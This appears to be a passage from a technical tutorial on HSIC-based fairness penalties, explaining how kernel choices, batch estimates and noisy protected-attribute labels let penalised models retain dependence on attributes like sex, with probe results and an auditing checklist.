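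With a linear kernel on the predictions, HSIC can be zero even when the predictions depend on the protected attribute. Suppose the predicted salaries of men and women are normally distributed around the same average of €50,000, with a standard deviation of €12,000 for men and €8,000 for women. HSIC is zero, but the model predicts more than €65,000 for 10.6% of men and only 3.0% of women. Since HSIC is already zero, penalizing it in training does not reduce this difference. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that the code released by Pérez-Suay and colleagues keeps the linear kernel on predictions even in its nonlinear version. For its own comparison, the paper uses a linear kernel on A as well. The penalty can then also miss average predictions that rise and then fall with age.

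A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth has nearly the same weakness. When the differences between predictions are small relative to σ,

exp(−(r − r′)²/(2σ²)) ≈ 1 − r²/(2σ²) − r′²/(2σ²) + rr′/σ².

Centring removes every term that involves only one of the two people and leaves rr′/σ², which is a linear kernel. The next table gives the MMD² between men's and women's predictions, to which HSIC is proportional:

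| Kernel on predictions | Averages €5,000 apart, both standard deviations €10,000 | Equal averages, standard deviations €8,000 and €12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = €10,000 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Gaussian, σ = €100,000 | 0.0024 | 0.00005 |
| linear, in thousands of euros | 25 | 0 |

The narrower kernel penalises both differences about equally, whereas the wider one barely penalises the difference in spread. Both kernels are characteristic, so an HSIC of exactly zero would guarantee independence, but training stops at a small positive value, where that guarantee doesn't apply.

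Tuning the bandwidth of the kernel on the protected attribute A during training can lower HSIC without changing any predictions. Li and colleagues point out that this kernel appears only in the penalty, so adjusting its bandwidth can reduce the objective while the unfairness stays the same.

A model can also lower the HSIC of an embedding by shrinking the coordinates that encode the protected attribute, without removing the information. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men. Dividing it by 100 cuts its contribution to a linear-kernel HSIC by a factor of 10,000, but the next layer can undo the change by multiplying by 100. With a Gaussian kernel, setting the bandwidth by the median rule doesn't prevent this if the other coordinates remain large.

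People training neural networks usually compute the penalty on small batches. FairSplit used batches of 128 images and the biased estimate of HSIC. For two groups of equal size whose predictions have an average similarity of 0.58, that estimate averages about 0.0017 even when the predictions are independent of A. The network can lower that average by making everyone's predictions more alike, regardless of A. A group with 5% of the data contributes only about six people to each batch, so the estimate is also noisy for the people who may need the most protection.

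Errors in the protected attribute lower the penalty too. If a share q of the labels for a binary attribute are flipped at random, HSIC with the equality kernel is multiplied by (1 − 2q)². With 10% wrong labels, 64% of it remains, and with 30%, only 16%. Shkabrii and colleagues' results on CelebA fit this. With 10% of labels flipped, FairSplit's gap in positive predictions rose from 18.3 to 28.3 points, and with 30% it was 53.1, no better than the ordinary network's. An auditor using the same wrong labels would underestimate the remaining dependence by the same factor.

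### Recovering the protected attribute

Shkabrii and colleagues checked what their penalty had missed by freezing the trained networks and fitting separate classifiers, called probes, to predict A from the final layer's input. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group, in per cent. The protected attribute is sex in Adult, race in UTKFace and the combination of sex and age in COMPAS.

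| Data and probe | Guessing | Ordinary network | HSIC on predictions | FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 50 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Adult, neural network | 50 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| UTKFace, linear | 33 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| UTKFace, neural network | 33 | 68.2 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| COMPAS, linear | 25 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 25.3 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 25 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 35.2 |

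On COMPAS, an auditor using only a linear probe would conclude that FairSplit had removed the protected attribute, but a neural network still predicted it better than chance. On Adult, FairSplit barely affected the neural network's accuracy at predicting the attribute. On CelebA photographs processed by CLIP, a large pretrained model, linear probes identified sex with 50% to 64% accuracy and neural networks with 89% to 97%. FairSplit trains with a Gaussian kernel, which could in principle detect all of this dependence.

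The predictions themselves may reveal sex less clearly than the embedding does, because the final layer may ignore most of what a probe finds. A penalty on the predictions alone does not require the network to remove A from its embedding. The information matters when someone uses the embedding for another purpose. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit with a nonlinear final layer instead of a linear one, the gap in positive predictions on CelebA rose from 18.3 to 23.1 points.

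The predictions fail a different test, however. The gap at the worst threshold, in the last column of the earlier table, is the statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at every possible cut-off. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a gap above about 6 points is significant at the 5% level. On Adult, the gap was 11.2 points after the penalty on predictions and 19.8 after FairSplit, although both gaps were below 2 points at the usual threshold. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that the scores cluster in a narrow range, where small shifts produce large gaps. With a gap of 19.8 points, someone who guesses sex from the score using the best cut-off still achieves a balanced accuracy of 60%.

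Research on removing concepts from embeddings has found the same problem without using HSIC as the penalty. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender from pretrained representations so that a classifier with a given kernel could no longer find it, but the protection did not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method designed to withstand nonlinear classifiers and measures how much useful information it loses as the erasure proceeds.

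### How to audit a penalised model

An auditor should assume that the model has already passed the test it was trained on, and look for dependence elsewhere:

1. Ask the developer which variable the penalty acted on, with which kernels and bandwidths, and which data they used to choose η.
2. Freeze the model and collect new records. Validation data are not fresh if the developer used them to pick the fairest version, as Shkabrii and colleagues did.
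3. Test Ŷ and R separately, since a penalty on predictions can increase the dependence of the residuals.
4. Use kernels that played no part in training, such as Gaussian kernels with a third and a tenth of the training bandwidth, a Laplacian kernel and the distance kernel. To combine them, take the smallest p-value and compare it with the smallest p-value from each shuffle of A, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5%.
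5. Train a flexible classifier to predict A from Ŷ on half of the new records, and measure its balanced accuracy on the other half. Shuffling A within the second half shows what accuracy chance would produce.
6. If anyone will reuse the embedding, probe that as well, with nonlinear classifiers.

The auditor should also compute HSIC with the developer's own kernel, on equally large samples of the training data and the new records. If HSIC is clearly higher on the new records, the model has overfitted the penalty. The auditor should keep the other kernels private until the developer has frozen the model, because a developer who knows them can add them to the penalty.
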